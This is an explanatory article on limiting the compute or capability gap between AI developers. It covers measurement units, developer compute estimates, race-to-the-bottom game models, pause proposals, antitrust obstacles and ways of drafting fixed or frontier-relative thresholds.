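# Compute parity thresholds between AI developers, and performance rankings as measures of progress

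## What does parity between AI developers mean?

A compute parity threshold is a limit on how far apart developers of artificial intelligence (AI) may be in the computation they use, or in what their models can do, before some consequence follows. The consequence might be a report to a regulator, a restriction on the leading developer, or a new round of talks between the parties. There is no settled literature under this name. Government rules on computation have so far mostly attached duties to any model above a fixed size, and have not regulated the gap between developers.

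People usually compare computing power across organisations by ranking it. The longest-running example is the TOP500, which has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers since 1993. But a limit on the gap between two developers must specify a quantity and a unit, not just an order. The choice of quantity matters because two developers can be level in one and far apart in another.

### Operations and operations per second

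An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts little by little as it processes data. This involves simple arithmetic on decimal numbers, and each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations needed to train a model.

The speed of a machine is a different thing: the number of operations it can perform each second, written FLOP/s. FLOP and FLOP/s differ as the length of a journey differs from the speed of the car. Heim and Koessler take the Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. If it runs at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A developer who wants 10^25 FLOP could therefore run about 53,000 of these chips for one week or 5,300 of them for ten weeks. The larger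 installation is ten times as fast, yet the training compute is the same. (Real training runs fall short of a chip's top speed, which matters to anyone who has to count one.)

A developer's compute stock is the computing capacity it owns or rents at a given time, whatever it uses that capacity for. The stock is measured as a processing speed, not as a total amount of computation. Developers use a mix of chips from several makers, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on the industry, converts each mix into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated processing speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's stock at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch worked out these figures from OpenAI's disclosures of its data centres' electrical power.

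### Four quantities in which developers can be level

The largest single training run is the measure of parity closest to the one used in existing law. It compares the training compute of each developer's biggest model. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A larger one may well exist, since data on the leading closed models are scarce after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

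Ranking developers by compute stock gives another order. SpaceXAI came only fifth in Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, with about a third of OpenAI's capacity. The ranking also depends on whether one counts the chips a developer owns or the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so counting ownership would put these two leading developers close to zero. It would also overstate the compute available to Google's AI division, Google DeepMind. Google owned around five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch's estimate, but DeepMind could use perhaps a third of them, and cloud customers and other Google services used much of the rest.

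Research compute is the part of the stock used to find out how to build models, as opposed to serving customers. It covers experiments, artificial training data, failed attempts and final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, a competitor of Z.ai. Measuring only final runs would therefore miss most of what all three companies did with their research chips. It could also change their ranking. Z.ai spent about one and a half times as much on research compute as MiniMax ($216 million against $141 million, over slightly different periods), but the estimated shares imply that MiniMax spent slightly more on final runs, about $32 million against $27 million. This reversal is uncertain because it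 relies on a rough guess at the cost of one MiniMax video model, and because dollars convert to FLOP at different rates for experiments and for finished runs.

Developers also divide their compute differently between research and serving customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If two developers had the same amount of compute, but one divided it as Anthropic did and the other as OpenAI did, the first would have about 1.3 times as much compute for research.

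Finally, output is what the models can do. One way to measure it is with a capability index, which statistically combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. The table shows Epoch's estimates of compute stock for December 2025 and each developer's highest score on the Epoch AI index by then.

| Developer | Compute stock, H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Highest-scoring model by end of 2025 | Index score |
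|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.97 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) | Llama 4 Maverick | 133.03 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) | Grok 4 | 146.91 |

Anthropic and Meta had similar compute stocks. Anthropic's median estimate was 1.2 times Meta's, but the intervals overlap so widely that Meta may have had more. In output, Anthropic scored 17 points higher than Meta on an index whose leading score rises by 14 points a year. SpaceXAI had the smallest stock of the five developers, but it also scored well above Meta.

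Timing explains part of this. Llama 4 Maverick dated from April 2025, and Epoch's table has no newer Meta model until Muse Spark, in April 2026, which scored 152.56. Anthropic's best model on the index at the time was Claude Opus 4.6, at 154.98. The gap had therefore shrunk from 17 points to fewer than three in a little over three months, which reflects when Meta chose to release a model more than how fast its researchers were learning. Any rule based on output would have to account for jumps like this.

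### Why compute is the usual yardstick

Training compute is worth measuring even if people care about output, because it is easier to count and more of it has on average given better models. Developers can estimate it before they start a run, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Heim and Koessler stress both advantages but call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives the best recent estimate of the link between compute and capability. It compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the training compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, which multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. A model at 50% would move to 69%, and another factor of ten would take it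 to 83%. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and adds fewer points. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, an older analysis by Denain, used a harder science test, GPQA Diamond, and found a similar pattern, with a gain of about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase above 10^24 FLOP.

How well training compute predicts the performance gap between two developers depends on whether they are at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance differences among the best models to compute, but only 32% across all 809 models. They estimate that tripling training compute raises the score of a model in the middle of the scale by about nine points, but they found that two models from the same company can differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they turn compute into performance. That variation can easily hide the effect of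 a threefold compute gap between two particular models. The data also come from one test and stop in early 2025. Compute is therefore a fair guide to the general position of frontier developers but a poor one for comparing two individual models. Researchers have tried to fix this by adjusting compute for better methods ("effective compute").

### Ratios, and what they mean in time

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) compares two kinds of limits on training compute. An absolute threshold is a fixed number of operations, such as 10^25 FLOP, regardless of what other developers do. A frontier-connected threshold moves with the largest training run to date, and might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. A parity threshold is also relative, but it is meant to limit the compute gap between developers rather than to identify which models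 a rule covers.

Gaps in compute make sense only as ratios. An extra 10^25 FLOP doubles the size of a 10^25 FLOP training run but adds only 2% to one as large as Grok 4's. Because training runs grow exponentially, a limit written as a fixed difference would tighten every year without anyone deciding that it should. Ratios also fit the link between compute and capability, since changes in test scores depend on the factor by which compute increases. Scores on a capability index, however, are compared by subtraction, because the zero on such a scale is set by convention.

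A ratio can be turned into a lag, the time that the developer behind needs to reach the level where the leader already is. Suppose that the leader has r times the compute of the follower, and that the follower's compute grows by a factor of g each year. After t years the follower has grown by g^t. It reaches the leader's present level when g^t = r, and taking logarithms on both sides gives

t = ln r / ln g.

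Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives g as 5, meaning that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A threefold gap is then ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68 years, or about 8 months, and a tenfold gap is 1.43 years, or about 17 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for g is 4 to 6, and using either end instead of 5 changes these results by up to a few months.

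| Gap in training compute | Lag at 4× a year | Lag at 5× a year | Lag at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.0 months | 5.2 months | 4.6 months |
| 3× | 9.5 months | 8.2 months | 7.4 months |
| 10× | 19.9 months | 17.2 months | 15.4 months |

The formula assumes that the follower's compute will grow smoothly and at the same rate as the whole frontier. A follower who cannot buy enough chips may grow more slowly. At 2.5× a year, it would take 30 months to cover a tenfold gap, rather than the 17 months the formula gives. Compute also grows in jumps, because training runs are months apart, so a single release can make a developer that looked a year behind look level.

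A lag also differs from the time it takes to catch up, because the leader keeps growing. If both developers' compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold gap stays threefold and the follower stays 8 months behind. The follower can catch up only by growing faster, and how long that takes depends on the difference between the two growth rates. If the follower grew sixfold a year and the leader fivefold, closing a threefold gap would take about six years.

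Converting a gap into time also requires the growth rate of the quantity being compared. For compute stock, the closest available figure is for OpenAI, whose stock Epoch AI estimates grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the difference in stock between Anthropic and Meta at the end of 2025 is about six weeks. Their difference in output is 17 points, which is more than 14 months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year. The release dates are consistent with this, since Anthropic had already passed Llama 4 Maverick's score in October 2024 with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

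### Rank and distance

A ranking shows the order of its entries but not the distance between them, so first and second place may differ by 1% or by a factor of ten. The TOP500 list of supercomputers publishes both rank and measured performance. For November 2008, TOP500's *Highlights* (2008) lists Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, first at 1.105 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s) and Jaguar, at Oak Ridge, second at 1.059, so Roadrunner led by 4%. Pleiades was third at 0.487 petaflop/s, according to KurzweilAI's *Two supercomputers now exceed petaflop/s barrier* (2008), which made Jaguar 2.2 times as fast as the machine one place below it.

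In June 2026, the Chinese machine LineShine took first place with 2.198 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is a thousand petaflop/s), more than 20% ahead of the runner-up (TOP500, 2026). The top ten were the same in the November 2026 list (TOP500, 2026). The American computer El Capitan, which had led until June, lost first place because a faster machine arrived, and it would have dropped the same number of places if that machine had been ten times as fast.

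The gaps between adjacent ranks are also uneven among AI developers. By Epoch's median estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI had 10% more compute stock than Google DeepMind in second place, while Meta in fourth had 62% more than SpaceXAI in fifth. The uncertainty intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. SpaceXAI's interval ends at 700,000 H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind's begins at about a million, so Google DeepMind almost certainly had more compute than SpaceXAI.

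## Why would anyone limit the gap, and how large a gap is tolerable?

How large a gap between AI developers is tolerable depends on the reason for limiting it. If the aim is to stop one developer or country from dominating the others, the gap has to stay too small to make domination possible. If the aim is a slowdown that everyone will keep to, the gap has to be acceptable to both sides, because a leader that fears losing its lead will not join, and neither will a follower that would be stuck in second place. If the aim is to preserve competition, the gap only has to be small enough that followers still think it worth competing. Some people instead want a large gap, with a careful developer far enough ahead to stop for safety work and still finish first.

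One long-standing reason to limit the gap is the fear that the leader will dominate everyone else. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world". Any estimate of how long a lead that would take is a guess. Some supporters of a deal between the United States and China think a lead of a few months could be fatal to the side behind. If three months were enough, and training compute grows fivefold a year, the leader would have to stay below 5^(3/12), or about 1.5, times the follower's compute. If it took a one-year lead, the limit could be close to five times.

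A limit meant to preserve competition could be looser. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) points to economic models of patent races in which a large gap can discourage the competitor behind. The limit would need to keep the gap below the point at which a follower gives up, which depends on the prize. A company two years behind might keep investing if second place still paid well.

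### Why a close race can be dangerous

The case for a lead rests largely on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow the team down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

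Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, the chance that its riskier AI works. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets s(1 − e). Cutting corners therefore pays when

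s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader sets its safety at Δ/e, the gap divided by the enmity. Any higher level would tempt the follower to overtake, and the leader has no reason to go lower, since it wins anyway. It therefore takes full precautions only when the gap is at least as large as the enmity. For two teams, this gives the following chances of disaster.

| Leader's advantage Δ | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
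|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This gives a minimum safe gap rather than a maximum. The gap is measured relative to the advantage a team gains by dropping every precaution, so converting it to months requires an assumption about how much precautions slow development. If full precautions would slow a developer by six months, the leader needs a lead of three months at e = 0.5 and six months at e = 1. If training compute grows fivefold a year, those leads correspond to about 1.5 and 2.2 times the follower's compute. If full precautions would slow a developer by two years, the ratios rise to 5 and 25. For comparison, OpenAI led Google DeepMind by two points on Epoch AI's capability index at the end of 2025, or about seven weeks of progress at the frontier's usual rate.

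Adding teams raises the chance of disaster when every team's capabilities are public, because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. The average distance between them is μ/(n + 1) for n teams. When μ and e are both 1, the overall chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. In this model, a parity rule that helped more developers catch up with the leaders would also raise the chance of disaster.

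Closeness between teams raises the risk only if they can see it. When each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', it sets its precautions by its own capability, and the danger comes from weak teams that happen to win. For two bitter rivals (e = 1) with μ = 4, which makes capability much more important than corner-cutting, the formulas give a 23% chance of disaster with public capabilities and 8% with private ones. For milder rivals (e = 0.5) with μ = 1, private capabilities are more dangerous, with a 56% chance of disaster compared with 42% for public ones. The risk is always lowest in a third case that Armstrong and colleagues consider, where teams do not know even their own capability.

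These results matter for parity thresholds because somebody has to measure the gap to enforce one, and the developers would probably learn its size. If they are bitter rivals, knowing it could increase the danger that the threshold was supposed to reduce.

### How much luck changes the result

In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its advantage. Real research is less predictable. Emery-Xu and colleagues generalised the model for two states by adding a parameter m, which they call decisiveness. If one state is ahead by d in performance (its capability minus its safety), it wins with probability

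1 / (1 + exp(−m·d)).

With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the 2013 model. When m is close to zero, neither state takes risks, because skipping precautions hardly improves its chances of winning.

Decisiveness also determines whether it helps for states to know how close they are. Public knowledge leads states to compete less when they are far apart but to cut corners when they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public capabilities are safer than private ones below m = 6 and more dangerous above it. This is because a leader with a close rival quickly loses its near-certain win as luck becomes more important. It then gains less from cutting corners, so it goes back to being careful, and its rival does the same.

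The paper illustrates this with four historical races:

- **Small gap, public.** The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which until then had not made speed a priority, put up its own satellite about four months later.
- **Small gap, private.** South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without setting off a race.
- **Large gap, public.** Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have not tried, and the gap between them and the nuclear powers is well known.
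- **Large gap, private.** In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

There is only one case for each combination, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it. In the missile race, though, the Americans were reacting to a gap that did not exist, and a parity rule based on bad estimates could provoke the same reaction.

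Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive (high m) when a new technology refines an existing one, and less decisive (low m) when researchers are still searching for something that works. Nuclear research was at that search stage in 1939–1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results. If developers mostly improve AI by applying known methods with more compute, their race is fairly decisive and closeness is dangerous. If the next advance depends on a new idea, the race is less decisive. Nobody has measured m for AI, and they admit that it is difficult to quantify.

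### When the follower is the danger

Stafford and colleagues found conditions under which a tie is safer than a gap. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. Knowledge has three levels, and at the highest the technology is completely safe. At the lower two, the risk depends on how close a state works to the limit of what it understands.

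One of their examples shows why catching up can help. A follower that deploys the best technology it has runs an 11% risk of disaster with each attempt. Once it has caught up, it can deploy something equally powerful that it understands better, at a risk of 1%. Two states that each take a 1% risk may be safer than one that takes an 11% risk, especially because the leader may rush to deploy before the follower causes a disaster.

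This holds only when enmity is high and the follower's weaker technology has a fair chance of winning. Otherwise, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds the opposite, that a tie is riskier because the follower waits until it has caught up before cutting corners. Risk is often lowest when the follower is so far behind that cutting corners would not help. Bitter rivals are therefore in most danger when the follower is too far behind to expect to win safely but close enough to win by cutting corners.

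The two models give different results because their assumptions about the follower's chances differ. In the 2013 model, a follower has to beat the leader's score, so a large lead protects the leader. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, either state can end the race in any period, and its chance of doing so does not depend directly on the other's lead. Waiting also makes the technology safer, an effect absent from the 2013 model. Which model suits AI better depends on whether a developer a year behind could still gain a decisive advantage by releasing something it does not understand.

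In both models, reducing enmity never increases the risk. Stafford and colleagues therefore warn against reading their result as advice to widen or narrow the gap between great powers, since building trust may work better than either.

### A gap that both sides can accept

An agreement to slow down requires a gap at which neither side gains by leaving the agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such an agreement. It is based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to seek them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. In the model, the follower stops its own research. In return, the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes permanently.

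In one example, the size of the gap determines whether the agreement holds. When the follower is one discovery behind, it breaks the agreement because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. At two discoveries behind, both sides keep to it. At three or more, the leader breaks it because the follower is no longer much of a threat. The tolerable gap therefore has both a minimum and a maximum, and a rule that only capped the gap would leave out the minimum.

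The upper limit on the gap explains why the leader cannot simply pay the follower to stay out. The follower would fall further behind each year until it could no longer threaten to return, and the leader would then stop paying. The follower foresees this and refuses the offer. Sharing discoveries keeps the follower close enough for its threat to remain credible, so the limit on the gap also enforces the agreement.

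The band exists only when the prize for reaching the most powerful AI first is large and the everyday benefits of AI research are moderate. If the everyday benefits are small, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race because the follower loses interest, and if they are very large, no gap prevents one. Stafford and Trager measure the gap in discoveries, so converting the figure of two into months or FLOP requires assumptions from outside their model.

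### What has been proposed

The clearest proposal for near-equality is in *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. It recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Under the plan, several companies in several countries would reach similar capabilities. Operators of the large data centres that train the most advanced models would have to publish their research, and governments would prohibit the very rapid progress that could come from AI systems automating AI research.

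In the 2013 model, comparable developers who know each other's position are the most dangerous competitors when enmity is high. The plan addresses this by taking away their freedom to race, so that cutting corners gains them nothing. Its weak point is that if the agreement fails, the parties would start racing from nearly the same position and would know it. The plan also needs the leader's consent, and the leader generally has less reason to want a deal than the side that is falling behind.

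Under Anthropic's policy, whether the company would pause development depends partly on its lead over competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the earlier scaling policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that, under the version that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July,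 still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

How large a "significant" lead must be depends on the length of the pause. A developer that stops for six months while its rivals continue needs a lead of more than six months to still be first when it resumes. At the end of 2025, two months before the new policy, Anthropic had no such lead and was five points behind OpenAI on Epoch AI's index. A lead condition also conflicts with parity, because if every developer paused only when well ahead and a rule kept them all level, none would ever pause alone.

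Developers could still pause together. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses an essay in which the Anthropic Institute says Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The Institute asks for well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and warns that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up during a slowdown. It is therefore asking for developers to keep their relative positions while they all slow down.

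In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The law firm Holland & Knight describes his proposal in three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits, possibly including limits on training compute and on using AI to improve AI. Finally, verified coordination would extend to governments such as China's. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call the same day.

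Amodei wants to slow AI development without giving up the American lead over China, which US controls on chip exports are also meant to preserve. His proposal therefore involves two gaps. Common limits would tend to keep companies in democracies at similar levels, while China would stay behind them until there was a global agreement. Stafford and Trager's model suggests that this second gap could be too wide as well as too narrow, because a leader with nothing to fear from the follower has less reason to make a deal.

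No publicly known agreement or bill sets a number for the gap that AI developers may have between them.

### Could competitors legally agree on a limit?

In the United States, competing companies that agreed on a parity threshold would risk breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat some kinds as illegal "per se", so companies cannot defend them by showing a good purpose. Agreements between competitors to limit output are normally illegal per se, and Felstead argues that a coordinated pause could be too, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

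Felstead writes about pauses, but the argument applies just as well to parity. Suppose the leading companies agreed that none would train a model with more than three times the compute of its nearest rival. The leader would be holding back a better product because its competitors had not caught up. The provisions that would make the rule work would also make the legal case easier to prove. Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for defecting help to show that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

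Courts may not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition gives better results. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on third parties. A company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out whether a court agreed.

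Companies could avoid the problem by acting without an agreement. A company that pauses on its own is not conspiring with anyone, but Anthropic concedes that such a pause would mostly just change who is in front. Holland & Knight suggests that companies could invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own development schedule. This looks much easier to defend in court, but it doesn't limit the gap.

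Another approach is to coordinate through an auditor. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, others pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the problem is under control. In one version, each company signs a separate contract with a common auditor, which runs the tests and decides on the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output, so a court could treat the arrangement as a restraint between competitors.

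The remaining answers require the government. Amodei's essay mentions government mediation or antitrust waivers. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead would like the guidance to explain when a pause would come under the rule of reason. The existing National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only what Holland & Knight call partial protection. Congress could remove most of the difficulty by making the limit compulsory, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies because they could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion.

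## How could a limit on the gap be written?

The drafter of a parity threshold could use parts of several laws and proposals, and the choice between them matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Developers A, B and C have trained models with 5 × 10^26, 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A's run is 2.5 times the size of B's and 12.5 times the size of C's, so if training compute grows fivefold a year, B is about 7 months behind and C about 19. Then A trains a new model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A's largest run is now 10 times the size of B's and 50 times the size of C's, which puts B about 17 months behind and C about 29, although B's and C's own models haven't changed.

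### A fixed cap

The strictest proposal for an absolute threshold comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which the treaty's authorities would monitor. Smaller runs would need no permission.

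MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the numbers. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so MIRI set the cap well below the compute used to train the largest existing models. A training run at the cap would cost about a million dollars. The lower limit of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model.

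This cap would do little to close the existing gap between developers. People could keep using models trained before the treaty, so A would keep a model 500 times the size of anything a newcomer could legally train. B could never train a model to match A's, so its 2.5-fold disadvantage would become permanent.

The cap also becomes less restrictive as methods improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and expects a treaty to take one to two years to come into effect. By then, a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that takes 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, and monitors would check that approved runs used only methods that existed before the treaty.

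The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP triggers duties but doesn't ban any model. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above this level poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against attack and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold and apply the duties to a smaller model that is just as capable. In the example, all three developers are covered from the start. A and C have the same duties, although A's new run is 200 times the threshold and C's is four times.

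The article discusses two ways to refine a fixed number. A law could have several tiers, with stricter duties for larger runs. Or it could state the limit in effective compute for a particular year, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. But there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute.

### A threshold that moves with the frontier

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow, which a frontier-connected threshold is meant to avoid. Kumar and Manning consider thresholds at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude below the largest run to date, which means about a third, a tenth and a thirtieth of its compute. They forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover, in five steps:

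1. They projected the compute available for all AI work. One estimate implied growth of 3.4 times a year, and past training runs implied 6.3 times. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, which makes about 4.1.
2. They assigned 40% of this compute to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They assumed that the largest run each year would usually take between 5% and 50% of all training compute.
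4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the largest typically took about 90% of the total, and those in the next factor of ten took about 9%.
5. They drew models at random within each size range until its compute ran out, and ran the whole simulation 1,000 times.

The table shows their median forecasts, with 90% intervals for 2028. The third row comes from subtracting each year's running total from the next.

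| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, running total | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, running total | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, new in the year | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Within 0.5 orders of magnitude, new in the year | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 (3–17) |
| Within 1 order of magnitude, new in the year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 (7–35) |
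| Within 1.5 orders of magnitude, new in the year | 20 | 22 | 24 | 23 (11–55) |

Kumar and Manning give running totals for the fixed thresholds and yearly figures for the moving ones, which exaggerates the contrast. When both are counted yearly, the number of new models above 10^25 FLOP still more than doubles between 2025 and 2028, while the number within a factor of ten of the largest run hardly changes.

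The reason is that growth in total compute cancels out. Suppose that all training compute in a year is T, the largest run takes a share s of it, and the average model in the top range is a times the size of the largest. The top range contains 0.9T of compute and its average model uses a·s·T, so the number of models in it is

0.9T / (a·s·T) = 0.9 / (a·s).

With s = 0.2 and a = 0.3, this gives 15 models for any value of T. By contrast, more models exceed a fixed threshold each time T increases.

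This steadiness therefore comes largely from an assumption in the forecast. Kumar and Manning draw the largest run's share from the same range in every year from 2025 to 2028, but the count depends on that share. If a stayed the same, a share of 5% would give 60 models and a share of 50% would give only 6. In the historical data, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. For 2024, when the largest model in the data was smaller than the previous year's, their median is 31. A regulator's workload could rise suddenly just because no developer had trained a new largest model.

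All the historical counts fall within the forecast's 90% intervals. This is a weak test of the forecast, because the intervals are wide and Kumar and Manning built the model using data from the same years. Their data also cover only notable models, such as ones that are widely cited or expensive to train, so they miss more models at low thresholds than at thresholds near the frontier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 counted as notable.

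Epoch AI used the same database to forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24 for the end of 2026, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. But it let the number of models near the frontier change over time. In its main scenario, the number trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute grows 11% a year and reaches 11 in 2030. Its other two scenarios give 3 and 56, depending on how many developers can afford the largest runs.

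To apply such a threshold, a regulator could fix the reference point for three months at a time, as Kumar and Manning suggest. The threshold would cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run at the start of the period. Developers would then know the limit before they began training. The regulator would still need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret.

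A moving threshold can also exempt models that are no safer than before. In the example, a limit of one tenth starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and covers A and B. A's new run raises the limit to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, exactly the compute used to train B's model. Another large run by A would remove B's duties. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between fixed and moving thresholds depends partly on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute size or from its position relative to the frontier.

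None of this restrains the leader, because the leader defines the frontier. A parity threshold would need to compare the leader with another developer. It could, for instance, bar developers from training a model with more than three times the compute of the largest model from any other developer. A could then use up to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, three times B's run, and its planned run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would break the rule.

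If the rule compared models instead of developers, A's own earlier model would be the second largest in the world, and A could keep training larger models, each three times the size of the last. If the rule compared A with every developer, A would be over the limit from the start because of C. Any small company could then block the leader, so the rule would need a list of the developers that count. It would also have to treat companies with a common owner as one developer, or A could set up a subsidiary as its nearest rival.

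### A limit tied to a rival's model

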